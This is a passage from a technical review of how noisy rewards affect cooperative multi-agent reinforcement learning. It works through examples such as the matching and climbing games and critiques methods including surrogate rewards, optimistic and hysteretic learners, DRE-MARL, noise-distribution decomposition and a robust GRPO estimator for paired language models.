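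Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish two types of learner. An independent learner uses only its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A joint action learner also sees the other agents' actions and keeps a value for each joint action. With centralised training, the learning algorithm uses all agents' observations and actions, but each agent later acts only on its own observations. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, focus on independent learners because robots often cannot observe one another's actions.

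For an independent learner, the mean reward of its own action $a_1$ is

$$\bar R_1(s,a_1)=\sum_{\mathbf a_{-1}}\pi_{-1}(\mathbf a_{-1}\mid s)\,R_1(s,a_1,\mathbf a_{-1})$$

where $\mathbf a_{-1}$ stands for the actions of the other agents and $\pi_{-1}$ for the probabilities with which they choose them. The reward for $a_1$ can therefore vary even if the game has no randomness and the sensor is perfect. Its mean also shifts whenever the others change their policies.

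*Distributional Reward Estimation for Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) names two causes of reward uncertainty in teams: interaction between the agents and disturbances such as a sensor's response to temperature. An independent learner observes only their combined effect on its reward.

### A partner mistaken for noise

Suppose two agents choose between actions A and B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 plays A with probability 0.6. A faulty sensor flips each reward with probability 0.1. If agent 1 plays A, it observes a reward of 1 with probability $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$. If it plays B, the probability is 0.42.

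Majority voting assumes that each action has one true reward, so it takes the reward to be 1 for A and 0 for B. It treats the other 42% of readings for each action as errors and estimates both flip rates at 0.42 instead of 0.1. The resulting surrogate rewards are 3.625 for an observed 1 and −2.625 for an observed 0. Because this correction removes the partner's influence as well as the noise, the surrogate rewards average exactly 1 for A and 0 for B, although the true means are 0.6 and 0.4.

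If the partner now plays A with probability 0.4, the estimates reverse, even though the game and the sensor are the same. The table gives the mean reward that each method assigns to A and B once it has enough data from a partner with a fixed policy. For the peer reward, the weight is 1 and agent 1 samples equally from its experience of the two actions.

| Reward used | Partner plays A 60% of the time | Partner plays A 40% of the time |
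|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Observed reward or reward regression | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
| Surrogate, flip rates from majority vote | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Distributional reward critic | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Peer reward | 0.08 and −0.08 | −0.08 and 0.08 |
| Surrogate, known flip rates | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

Every method ranks the two actions correctly, so the mistake does no harm if agent 1 only has to choose between A and B. It matters when the agent compares the game with another option. If the agent could skip the game for a payment of 0.8 that it observes correctly, it should skip, because it can earn at most 0.6 on average by playing. With majority voting, it expects 1 from playing A, so it plays and earns 0.2 less on average than it would by skipping.

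The mistake can also correct itself. If the partner is learning too, agent 1's strong preference for A gives the partner more reason to play A. Once both always play A, A's true reward is 1, and new readings give the correct flip rate of 0.1. This does not happen in competitive games. If one agent wins when the actions match and the other wins when they differ, the best policy for each is to choose at random. Agent 1 might then observe a 1 on 51 of 100 tries of A and 49 of 100 tries of B. Majority voting would estimate both flip rates at 0.49 and turn readings of 1 and 0 into 25.5 and −24.5.

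### Which assumptions fail, and for which methods

A partner that randomises its actions breaks the assumption that the true reward is deterministic. Wang and colleagues need this assumption only to estimate the confusion matrix, whereas the distributional reward critic of Chen and colleagues relies on it to recover the true reward. The general version of the critic can avoid the problem if the next state shows what the partner did. Peer rewards and reward regression allow random rewards, so this particular problem does not affect them.

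With more actions, the most frequent reward may not distinguish good actions from bad ones. Suppose there are three actions, the partner plays them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and agent 1 again earns 1 for a match. The most frequent reading is 0 whichever action agent 1 takes. The critic therefore changes every reward to 0, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Majority voting assigns a true reward of 0 to all three actions, which leaves no data for estimating how often the sensor misreads a 1.

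Reward regression predicts one reward for each observation and action. Hu and colleagues object that in a team the same observation and action can lead to different rewards, and they report that the method's results got worse as the number of agents and the reward uncertainty grew. Their objection is too strong when the partner's policy is fixed, because an agent that maximises expected reward needs only the mean reward. It is stronger when the partner's policy changes, because the mean then depends on when the agent collected its data.

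For example, suppose agent 1 tries each action 1,000 times while the partner plays A with probability 0.6, and the partner then switches to 0.4. A plain average of all readings still favours A until agent 1 has tried each action about 1,000 more times. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the ranking reverses after about seven tries of each action on average. But this learning rate also makes each estimate fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.11, while the two actions differ by only 0.16.

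The proof that Q-learning converges fails for the same reason, because it assumes that the mean reward and the transition probabilities stay fixed. Claus and Boutilier give a weaker guarantee for repeated cooperative games with a single state. The agents almost surely settle on an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own action, if the learning rates shrink in the usual way, every agent keeps trying all its actions, and the share of exploratory choices falls to zero. They are not guaranteed to find the best equilibrium, and Claus and Boutilier warn that convergence may take too long to be useful in complicated games.

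Exploration by the other agents also adds to the corruption budget. Suppose each episode is a single decision, and agent 1 treats its partner's exploratory actions as corruption of an otherwise fixed problem. If the partner explores in 10% of episodes, the budget grows in proportion to the number of episodes and the regret bounds are no longer useful, as in the shower example. Matignon and colleagues show that if $n$ agents each explore at rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one explores is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With six partners and a rate of 10%, at least one partner explores in 47% of episodes. The budget grows more slowly than the number of episodes only if exploration falls toward zero and the partners' policies settle.

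Sensor errors may also depend on what the partner does. Suppose the partner plays A with probability 0.45, and the sensor's flip rate is 0.1 when the partner plays A and 0.3 when the partner plays B. Agent 1 should play B, which has a true mean reward of 0.55. But it observes a 1 on 57% of its tries of A and only 43% of its tries of B, so reward regression and peer rewards favour A. The surrogate reward also favours A if the agent uses the overall flip rate of 0.21, because the corrected means are then 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B.

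In this game, agent 1 could fix the problem by using a separate confusion matrix for each of its own actions. When it plays A, a true reward of 1 means the partner also played A, so $e_+=0.1$ and $e_-=0.3$. When it plays B, the two rates swap. This works only because agent 1's action and the true reward together identify the partner's action. With three or more actions, a mismatch could come from several partner actions, and the correct flip rates would change with the partner's policy.

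Methods that learn a reward machine need labels that record the events the reward depends on. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of about 1 for bringing a parcel to the office, but only if a second robot has already delivered a signed form. If the first robot's labels record only its own pick-ups and arrivals, the same sequence of labels sometimes earns about 1 and sometimes 0. With a noise bound of 0.1, no stochastic reward machine of any size fits both results. If the labels also record the form's delivery, a machine can track both deliveries. The second robot's learning then affects how often the labels occur, but not how the reward depends on them.

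### What known flip rates still guarantee

When the flip rates are known, the surrogate reward gives the correct means in the matching game because it is unbiased for each true reward. Averaging the surrogate over any mixture of true rewards therefore gives the mean of that mixture, whether the mixture comes from chance, a partner or both. With a flip rate of 0.1, the surrogate is 1.125 for an observed 1 and −0.125 for an observed 0. These values remain correct when the partner changes its policy because they depend only on the sensor's flip rate.

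Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result for teams. Their agents share a reward and exchange messages during training, but act without communicating afterwards. Noise can corrupt the messages, and Zhu and colleagues treat this as noise in the reward to simplify the analysis. The reward has two levels, and noise flips it with the same probability $e$ in both directions and for every agent. The surrogate rewards follow the single-agent formula, with both flip rates equal to $e$.

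The proof extends the result from one reward to a sum of rewards by working backwards from the end of an episode. At the last step, the value of a joint action is its mean reward, so the average surrogate value is correct. If the surrogate values are correct on average at step $t+1$, they are correct on average at step $t$, because each is a surrogate reward plus the discounted value of the next step.

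The theorem concerns the value of a given joint policy and does not show that agents using these rewards will learn a good one. It also requires $e$ to be below one half and the noise to be independent of the agents' actions. The formula needs the value of $e$, and the proof gives no way to estimate it. Zhu and colleagues use the surrogate reward as a step in analysing variance. The techniques they propose and test are a correction that reduces the variance of policy updates and a penalty that helps the agents learn values.

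A stronger guarantee holds if one central learner sees the state and chooses every agent's action. A fully cooperative Markov game is then an ordinary MDP with a very large set of actions, so the convergence proof of Wang and colleagues applies directly.

### Joint actions, extra variance and shared sensors

If the flip rates are unknown, recording joint actions makes majority voting work again. In the matching game, the true reward is always 1 when both agents play A and 0 when they play different actions. With a flip rate of 0.1, about 90% of the readings for each joint action are correct, so the vote recovers the rewards and the flip rate.

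The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Seven independent learners with five actions each have 35 table entries per state between them, while a table of joint actions has $5^7=78{,}125$. Collecting five reward readings for each joint action would take 390,625 steps in every state, even if the agents spread their choices evenly. With a flip rate of 0.1, the majority of five readings is wrong 0.86% of the time, so about 670 joint actions would still be assigned the wrong reward.

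The agents can estimate a single shared matrix of error rates from votes on a few frequent joint actions, provided these include every reward level and the error rates are the same everywhere. Once the agents know the rates, they can return to tables of their own actions and use surrogate rewards. A reward model for joint actions does not allow this shortcut, because it must predict the rewards themselves. Hu and colleagues report that modelling the distribution of rewards over joint actions did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they used a separate model for each agent instead.

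Even with the right flip rates, the surrogate adds to the variance caused by the partner. When agent 1 plays A in the matching game, its surrogate reward has a variance of 0.38, of which 0.24 comes from the partner's choices and 0.14 from the corrected sensor noise. At a flip rate of 0.3, the partner still contributes 0.24, but the noise contributes 1.31. Recording the joint action leaves only the variance caused by the sensor in each table entry.

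Zhu and colleagues prove that policy updates based on their surrogate values vary at least as much as those in centralised training with true rewards. They also cite earlier work showing that updates in centralised training can vary more than those of agents trained separately, because a value that depends on the joint action changes when the other agents act differently.

When all agents earn the same reward, they can also compare their readings of it. If seven agents have separate sensors that each flip the reward with probability 0.1, the majority reading at a single step is wrong only 0.27% of the time. This works even if the true reward is random, because all seven agents read the same outcome. But if they share one sensor, their readings agree even when they are wrong, and the error rate stays at 10%.

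Shared errors also distort the agents' rewards in the same direction. Suppose the two agents in the matching game have just played different actions. With one shared sensor, both receive a false reward of 1 with probability 0.1, which gives each a reason to repeat its action. With separate sensors, both receive a false reward with probability only 0.01. The surrogate reward is unbiased for each agent in either case.

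### Noise mistaken for a partner

Methods designed for teams can make the opposite mistake. Claus and Boutilier introduced the climbing game, in which two agents choose among three actions and receive the same payoff:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents do best if they both play a, but an agent that tries it alone risks losing 30. If agent 2 explores uniformly at random, agent 1's average payoff is −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Independent Q-learners therefore tend to start with c. In the runs that Claus and Boutilier describe, one agent then discovers that b yields 6 while the other stays with c. The other agent then switches to b too, and both receive 7. Neither gains by switching away from b alone, and switching to a would lower its payoff by 37.

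Joint action learners do not automatically avoid this. Claus and Boutilier found that they did only somewhat better than independent learners in a simple matching game. They learn a value for each joint action but then average these values over the partner's predicted actions, which gives much the same numbers as an independent learner's table.

An optimistic learner treats low payoffs as its partner's mistakes. In Lauer and Riedmiller's algorithm, as described by Matignon and colleagues, each agent raises its estimate for an action when it sees a better result and never lowers it. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates become 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. Agent 2 also values a most highly, so both choose it. With an added rule for choosing between equally good joint actions, the algorithm provably finds an optimal joint policy in any deterministic cooperative Markov game.

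Random rewards break the guarantee for optimistic learners. *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Kapetanakis and Kudenko, 2002) describes a variant of the climbing game in which the payoff when both agents play b is 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is still 7. An optimistic learner keeps the 14 as its estimate for b and discards the zeros, so it prefers b to a. The two agents then earn 7 on average instead of the certain 11 they would get if both played a.

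Zero-mean sensor noise can cause the same failure even when the game has no randomness. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 affects every reward. If the agents have both played a 10 times and both played b 1,000 times, the highest reading averages about 15.6 for a and 16.7 for b. The maximum rises with the number of tries, so the agents favour whatever they have tried most. Ordinary Q-learning would average this noise out.

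### How much to forgive

Hysteretic learners, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, are a compromise. They use a learning rate $\alpha$ when a result is better than the current estimate and a smaller rate $\beta$ when it is worse. Low rewards still count, but for less. If an action pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, the estimate settles around

$$Q=\frac{14\,\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

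At $\beta=\alpha$ this is the true mean of 7, and at $\beta=0$ it is the optimist's 14.

The same kind of calculation shows how the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ affects the first choice in the random-payoff version of the climbing game. The table gives the values on which agent 1's estimates settle, assuming that agent 2 plays uniformly at random and that the learning rates are small.

| $\beta/\alpha$ | a | b | c | Agent 1 prefers |
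|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 14 | 5 | b |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 | a |
| 1 | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | c |

Both agents prefer a only if the ratio is between about 0.07 and 0.14. Below this range, at least one agent prefers the gamble, and above it, at least one avoids the risk of losing 30. The range depends on the payoffs, which the agents do not know in advance. Matignon and colleagues found that hysteretic learners also need exploration that decreases over time, and they describe this schedule as difficult to set and dependent on knowledge of the problem.

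Lenient learners ignore most low rewards at first, when partners are still exploring, and become less forgiving about an action each time they choose it. This should eventually give them accurate averages, but possibly too late. If early optimism leads both agents to play b, each will later learn that b yields only 7 on average. But an agent that switches to a while its partner stays with b still loses 30, so neither has a reason to switch, even with a correct estimate. Matignon and colleagues acknowledge that lenient learners may overestimate actions when rewards are noisy. They left lenient learners out of their experiments because the parameters were too hard to tune and earlier tests had found results equivalent to those of Kapetanakis and Kudenko's method.

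That method favours actions that often produce their highest observed reward. Kapetanakis and Kudenko report that their independent learners almost always reached the best joint action, even when failed coordination was heavily penalised. But a follow-up to their work, *Learning to Coordinate Using Commitment Sequences in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2005), reports that the approach failed in fully stochastic environments. In the fully stochastic climbing game, every joint action has two possible payoffs, so an agent may receive a low reward by chance even when its partner has cooperated.

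A later version by Matignon and colleagues scores each action by combining its average reward $Q$ with its highest reward $Q_{\max}$. The weight is $F$, the estimated frequency of the highest reward:

$$E=(1-F)\,Q+F\,Q_{\max}$$

Suppose the partner always plays the matching action. Then a scores 11. The gamble on b has $F=0.5$, so it scores $0.5\times7+0.5\times14=10.5$, and the agent correctly prefers a. If the chance of receiving 14 were 0.6 instead, b would average 8.4 but score about 11.8, and the agent would choose b.

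Continuous noise causes a different problem, because the highest observed reward almost never occurs twice. The estimated frequency $F$ falls towards zero after each new maximum, and the score approaches the ordinary average. In the climbing game, that average favours c while the partner is still exploring widely.

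## Modelling reward noise in teams of agents

Optimistic and lenient learners use the observed reward unchanged and adjust only how strongly they respond to it. Other methods model the reward so that an agent can separate the effect of its own action from the effects of its teammates' actions and sensor noise.

### Extracting one agent's share

The agents in a team often receive a single shared reward. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, treat the part that comes from the other agents as noise that drifts over time. From one agent's point of view, the shared reward $g_t$ is the value of its own state plus a background term $b_t$, which moves by a small random amount $z_t$ at each step:

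$$g_t=r(s_t)+b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+z_t$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 in state X and 0 in state Y, but observes only the sum of its own reward and its teammates' contribution. That contribution is 5 at first and 9 once the teammates have learned their jobs. If the robot spends its early steps in X and its later ones in Y, the observed reward averages about 6 in X and 9 in Y, so Y looks better. But when the robot moves from X to Y, the observed reward drops by about 1, because the teammates' contribution hardly changes in a single step. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity, uses these short-term changes to estimate the robot's own rewards, $r$, and the teammates' contribution, $b_t$, together.

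The filter can recover only the differences between states' values, because adding 1 to every state's value and subtracting 1 from the background gives the same readings. As with peer rewards, the missing constant matters when the robot controls the length of an episode. The model also assumes that the teammates add the same amount whatever the robot does. In the matching game, where both agents earn 1 for choosing the same action, a background term can't represent a partner who switches from A to B, because the switch raises the value of B and lowers the value of A.

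Proper and Tumer (2013), in *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal*, learn a model of the team's reward and use it to calculate a reward for each agent. This difference reward is the team's predicted reward minus the prediction for the same situation without that agent's contribution. If the model predicts 6 with a robot and 4 without it, the robot receives 2. If a sensor adds 1 to every team reward, both predictions rise by 1 and the constant error cancels out. Errors that depend on the robot's actions remain, and the model has to predict rewards for situations that the team may rarely have seen.

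### A prediction for every action

Hu and colleagues give each agent its own reward model and call the method DRE-MARL. From the agent's observation, the model predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each of its $K$ possible actions, with means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$. When the agent takes action $k$ and observes $r_k$, training minimises

$$-\log p(r_k\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k)+0.1\,\lVert\sigma\rVert_1+10\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

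The first term fits the distribution to the reading, and the second discourages wide distributions. The third, which has a large weight of 10, pulls the predicted means of different actions together. If the agent takes all actions equally often, the predicted gaps between actions are only 1/21 of the gaps in the data when the fitted standard deviation stays at 1, and 5/6 when it is 0.1.

The agent then builds a vector $m$ that contains the observed reward for the action it took and predictions for all the others. It averages the vector using its policy's current probabilities:

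$$\bar R=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi(a_j\mid o)\,m_j$$

This average trains a central critic, a network that learns the value of the team's observations and helps to train every agent's policy.

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its model correctly predicts mean rewards of 2, 1 and −1. It takes the first action, and a noisy sensor reads 5. The reward vector combines this reading with the model's predictions for the other two actions, giving $(5,1,-1)$. Its weighted average is $0.5\times5+0.3\times1-0.2\times1=2.6$. A correct reading of 2 would have given 1.1, so a sensor error of 3 becomes an error of 1.5 for the critic. If the agent had taken the third action, the same sensor error would have become 0.6. Averaged over many steps, the variance from the sensor is $0.5^3+0.3^3+0.2^3=0.16$ times its original size.

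This protection disappears as the policy becomes certain. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the critic still receives 94% of the sensor's variance. Biased noise also remains, as it does with reward regression.

The method uses the distributions less than its name suggests. Agents can draw random rewards from them to encourage exploration, but Hu and colleagues use the means when they want to reduce uncertainty, and the fitted means then work like point predictions. The method differs from ordinary reward regression mostly in averaging over actions and penalising differences between them.

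The policy update can use any of several versions of the reward. The main results use the observed reward unchanged, so the 5 in the example enters the update in full and the averaging helps only the critic. Another version uses the plain average of the vector. If the predictions are accurate, that average is the same whichever action the agent took, here $(2+1-1)/3\approx0.67$. The immediate reward then does not favour any action, and the agent can learn only from the value of the situation that follows.

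### What the tests measure

Hu and colleagues used nine scenarios, made up of three simulated tasks in three sizes each. In cooperative navigation, agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. In the reference task, each agent has a target that only a partner knows, and the partner has to communicate it. In treasure collection, some agents pick up treasure and deliver it to others that act as banks. The baselines include point prediction and five methods without a reward model. A separate comparison includes a model of rewards for joint actions.

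Hu and colleagues rescale the scores in each scenario so that the best method gets 10 and the worst gets 0, which lets them average results across scenarios with very different scores. DRE-MARL averages 9.80, compared with 9.10 for point prediction and 9.08 for MADDPG, which trains central value networks on all agents' observations but has no reward model. MAAC, which also uses a central value network but with an attention mechanism, averages 8.09. MAPPO, a team version of PPO, averages 6.49. QMIX, which combines the agents' individual values into a team value, averages 4.76, and independent Q-learning averages 1.99.

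The rescaling hides large differences when one method fails badly. In the largest treasure task with action bonuses, DRE-MARL scored 10% less than MADDPG, but its rescaled score is still 9.5 because the scale extends down to independent Q-learning's score of −32,136. On the original scores, DRE-MARL was best in 15 of the 27 combinations of scenario and reward setting. The next table gives average scores for the largest version of each task.

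| Reward setting | Task | DRE-MARL | Point prediction | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Navigation | −8,138 | −8,418 | −8,938 |
| Exact | Reference | −1,524 | −1,542 | −3,102 |
| Exact | Treasure | −5,076 | −5,260 | −5,699 |
| Natural disturbance | Navigation | −8,605 | −8,792 | −9,365 |
| Natural disturbance | Reference | −1,676 | −1,570 | −2,968 |
| Natural disturbance | Treasure | −5,340 | −5,515 | −5,847 |
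| Action bonus | Navigation | 133 | −2,900 | −122 |
| Action bonus | Reference | 6,340 | 2,884 | 4,981 |
| Action bonus | Treasure | 29,193 | 20,437 | 32,421 |

The "natural disturbance" is very mild. It multiplies the exact reward by 1.05 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the smallest navigation task, the exact reward averages about −6 per step, so the noise is less than 1% of it. The multiplication alone would change DRE-MARL's score in that task from −154 with exact rewards to −162, close to the reported −161. The same calculation comes within 3% of the reported score in eight of the nine scenarios.

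The third setting is supposed to represent uncertainty caused by interaction between agents, but its formula does not include the partners' actions. Each agent receives a bonus with a mean equal to the number of the action it chose and a standard deviation of only 0.001, so action 3 always earns about 3 extra. If the environment adds up the agents' rewards after the bonuses, partners' choices do shift each agent's total, but unlike in the matching game, they never change what its own action is worth.

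These bonuses also count towards the score and can dominate it, so the setting largely measures how well each method collects them. DRE-MARL gains most of its lead over point prediction here. In the other two settings, the methods are usually within 10% of each other.

To separate performance on the task from the bonuses, Hu and colleagues also trained agents on individual rewards with bonuses and then scored them without the bonuses, in the navigation and reference tasks. The main version of DRE-MARL had an average rescaled score of 7.02, below point prediction at 8.59 and MADDPG at 8.99. The version of DRE-MARL with the highest average, 9.80, took the mean of the reward vectors over actions and agents before updating the policies. This probably helped because it removes most of an agent's incentive to chase its own bonus. The choice between versions therefore depends on whether the bonuses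 are part of the true reward, which an agent facing real noise would not know.

The main results are most clearly weak in treasure collection. With action bonuses, MAPPO did best in the smallest version of the task and MADDPG did best in the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the attention mechanism in their critic, since MAAC, which also uses attention, did badly too. They write that their reward estimation improves on MAAC by at least 50% in these tasks, but in the smallest version their method scored 2,567 and MAAC scored 1,776, an improvement of 45%.

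They acknowledge that the designer has to assume a shape for the reward distribution, and that averaging over actions works only when the agent has finitely many. To address the first limit, they suggest building the distribution from several simple ones.

### Dividing a noisy reward among the agents

Geng, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use such a combination for a reward shared by $N$ agents. They fit a Gaussian mixture with one component per agent:

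$$\hat P(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathcal N(r;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. A network predicts the mean and variance of agent $i$'s component from that agent's own observation and action. The component becomes the agent's local reward, and the agent learns the whole distribution of its future returns, not just their average. Training reduces the squared gap between the fitted and actual reward densities. Because many different mixtures can fit the same data, two penalties keep the weights close to equal and restrain the component means.

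Geng and colleagues argue that if every agent improves its local return, the team's return also improves. This holds when the weights are fixed, because the team's expected return is then the weighted sum of the local ones. Their theorem also allows the weights to change from step to step, and then the claim can fail. Suppose an agent can earn a local reward of 3 now, when its weight is 0.1, or 2 at the next step, when its weight is 0.9. Without discounting, it prefers the 3, which adds 0.3 to the team's return, although the 2 would have added 1.8. The published algorithm avoids this problem by learning a single set of weights for all steps.

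A bigger difficulty is that a mixture model treats each reading as coming from one randomly chosen component, whereas the team's reward is the sum of the robots' contributions. Suppose one robot contributes 4 and another contributes 6, so the total is always 10. With equal weights, the only good fit puts both components at 10. Each robot then receives the full team reward, so the fit can't be used to work out how much each one contributed.

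The local rewards also cannot represent the kind of cooperation the matching game requires. If each agent's mean depends only on its own action, the weighted means for the joint actions AA and BB must add up to the same total as those for AB and BA, but the true totals are 2 and 0. An agent's observation could help if it revealed the partner's choice, but it can't because the agents act simultaneously.

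The division can be arbitrary. In one of the paper's checks, Geng and colleagues fitted three components to normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. The fit was close, but the components had means of about 5.4, −0.5 and −4.4, with roughly equal weights. On average, an agent assigned the first component would receive a false bonus, and one assigned the third would receive a false penalty.

The penalty on the means is supposed to limit this. As printed, its formula compares each mean with the sum of all the means, which would push them all towards zero, so the intended term was probably the average. Removing the penalty made the method worse than MAPPO in one test. If the penalty makes all the means nearly equal, each agent learns from a smoothed version of the team reward, and the smoothing may matter more than dividing that reward among the agents.

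Learning distributions takes a lot of data, so Geng and colleagues generate extra rewards with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. As published, the model takes a reward and a step number as input, but not the agents' observations or actions. The generated rewards can therefore match the overall spread of the data, but they cannot show which action led to which reward. In experiments where part of the data was hidden, the generated rewards improved performance unless too little real data remained. Geng and colleagues suggest generating no more than half of the rewards.

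The agents can also use the return distributions to seek or avoid risk. But when the spread in returns comes from a faulty sensor, a cautious agent may avoid an action whose true reward is reliable. In the paper's tests, no attitude to risk was best across all tasks, and ordinary expected values worked best in a task where agents spread out over landmarks.

### Results under zero-mean noise

Geng and colleagues tested their method on five small particle tasks and ten battles from the video game StarCraft II. They added five types of noise to the shared reward, including normal noise and mixtures of skewed distributions. All five have a mean of zero, so the tests cover variance and instability but not bias. Of the six methods trained on noisy rewards, theirs had the highest average score in 53 of the 75 combinations of task and noise.

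The next table shows six of the battles under normal noise. The names give the units on each side, so "3s vs 3z" means three stalkers against three zealots, and "m" stands for marines. The last two columns show results with noisy rewards.

| Battle | MAPPO, no noise | MAPPO | Noise decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 12.11 | 8.27 | 11.64 |
| 8m | 4.98 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 2s3z | 6.83 | 2.97 | 7.72 |
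| 3s vs 3z | 0.00 | 2.76 | 4.79 |
| 5m vs 6m | 4.60 | 2.40 | 4.83 |
| 8m vs 9m | 4.49 | 1.89 | 1.54 |

Some of these results are hard to explain by noise removal. In "3s vs 3z", MAPPO scored 0.00 with exact rewards and 2.76 with noisy ones, so something other than noise held back the noise-free runs. In "8m", the new method scored 0.48 under plain normal noise but 10.90 under another type of noise, more than twice the noise-free MAPPO score. The method changes how agents learn values as well as how they treat noise, and the comparison lacks a run of the same method with exact rewards, which is needed to tell how much of the gain comes from handling noise.

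Hu et al. and Geng et al. each chose their own noise, so their results are difficult to compare. A common benchmark would help, but even a large recent one leaves out reward noise. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao et al., 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on 18 tasks, including robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids. The experiments disturbed policies in 13 ways, of which six affect observations, six affect actions and one changes the environment. The disturbances began only after training, so the experiments could not measure how noisy rewards affect learning. The study also found that robustness to one type of disturbance often does not carry over to another, so its results are weak evidence about reward noise.

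### A robust average for collaborating language models

Language models can also train as a team. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pair two models that each answer a question, criticise the other's answer and then rewrite their own. With $R^{\text{ans}}$ for the score of a first answer and $R^{\text{rw}}$ for the score of a rewritten one, model 1's reward is

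$$R_1=R^{\text{rw}}_1+\gamma\left(R^{\text{rw}}_2-R^{\text{ans}}_2\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the partner's improvement, which rewards useful criticism, and not a discount factor. The improvement is a difference between two scores, so a constant error in the grader cancels out of it. Random errors add up. If the three scores have independent errors of equal variance and $\gamma=1$, the error in the reward has three times the variance of the error in a single score.

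Li and colleagues base their training on GRPO, but replace the average reward that GRPO subtracts with an estimate that extreme rewards affect less. Their estimate is a version of the median of means, which Zhuang and Sui used for heavy-tailed rewards, but it uses a robust centre for each block of rewards instead of the mean.

The centre of a block is the value $x$ that minimises the average of the following loss, where $\epsilon$ is the distance from $x$ to a reward:

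$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\left[\left(1+\frac{(\epsilon/c)^2}{2-\alpha}\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right]$$

The scale $c$ sets what counts as a large distance, and lowering $\alpha$ reduces the influence of distant rewards. At $\alpha=c=1$, a reward at distance $\epsilon$ pulls the estimate with strength $\epsilon/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$, which is 0.71 at distance 1, 0.89 at distance 2 and almost exactly 1 at distance 100. In an ordinary average, a reward at distance 100 would pull 100 times as strongly as one at distance 1. The algorithm fits $\alpha$ and $c$ to each block by maximum likelihood, because choosing them to minimise the loss would drive $\alpha$ ever lower.

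The published formula still divides by the batch's standard deviation, which an extreme reward can also distort. Suppose a batch of eight answers has four rewards of 1, three of 0 and one false reward of 100. The average is 13 and the standard deviation is about 33. Ordinary GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of −0.36 and the wrong ones −0.40, so it discourages both. With a robust centre of 0.57, the average of the seven ordinary rewards, the advantages become +0.013 and −0.017. These have the correct signs but are tiny, and the answer with the false reward still has an advantage of about 3.

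Li and colleagues prove error bounds for their estimator, assuming that rewards are independent and have the same distribution. If the variance is finite and the sample is large, the estimator needs about 57% more samples than an ordinary average to be as accurate. If the variance is infinite but extreme rewards meet the condition that Zhuang and Sui assume, large errors are much less likely than with an ordinary average. Neither result covers the main experiments, because they use Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The estimator can still work there because a Cauchy distribution is symmetric around a well-defined centre.

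Three language models were trained on 7,500 maths problems with noisy rewards. The paper gives two comparisons for each model, and the table shows their averages as percentages of problems solved. Each cell lists the GRPO baseline first and the new method second.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.5 → 56.1 | 22.5 → 30.0 | 45.5 → 45.8 | 13.4 → 14.7 |
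| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 → 50.7 | 21.3 → 25.0 | 39.5 → 41.5 | 17.5 → 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 → 77.5 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 62.0 → 61.7 | 28.2 → 29.4 |

The largest gains are on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so the biggest improvement, 10 percentage points, is four more correct answers. The smaller Qwen model's new average there, 30.0%, only matches its score before training. No gain on MATH500, which has 500 problems, exceeds 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score near 50%. In one comparison, the larger Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder problems, fell from 16.7% to 10.0%, although Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

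The robust estimator may not account for all of the gains. Li and colleagues say the baseline replaces both of their additions, the estimator and the three-stage interaction, with standard GRPO. In a separate test with the larger Qwen model, the interaction alone raised the AMC23 score from 47.5% to 60%.

Li and colleagues also contaminated different shares of the rewards, both across groups of answers and within them, and report that their method outperformed the baseline on MATH500 in every case. In a drone navigation test, replacing the average in GRPO with the robust estimate raised the success rate in unfamiliar environments from 2.3% to 4.7%. That test used a single agent, and they left interaction between several agents to future work.

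## Planning for the worst case over a set of reward functions

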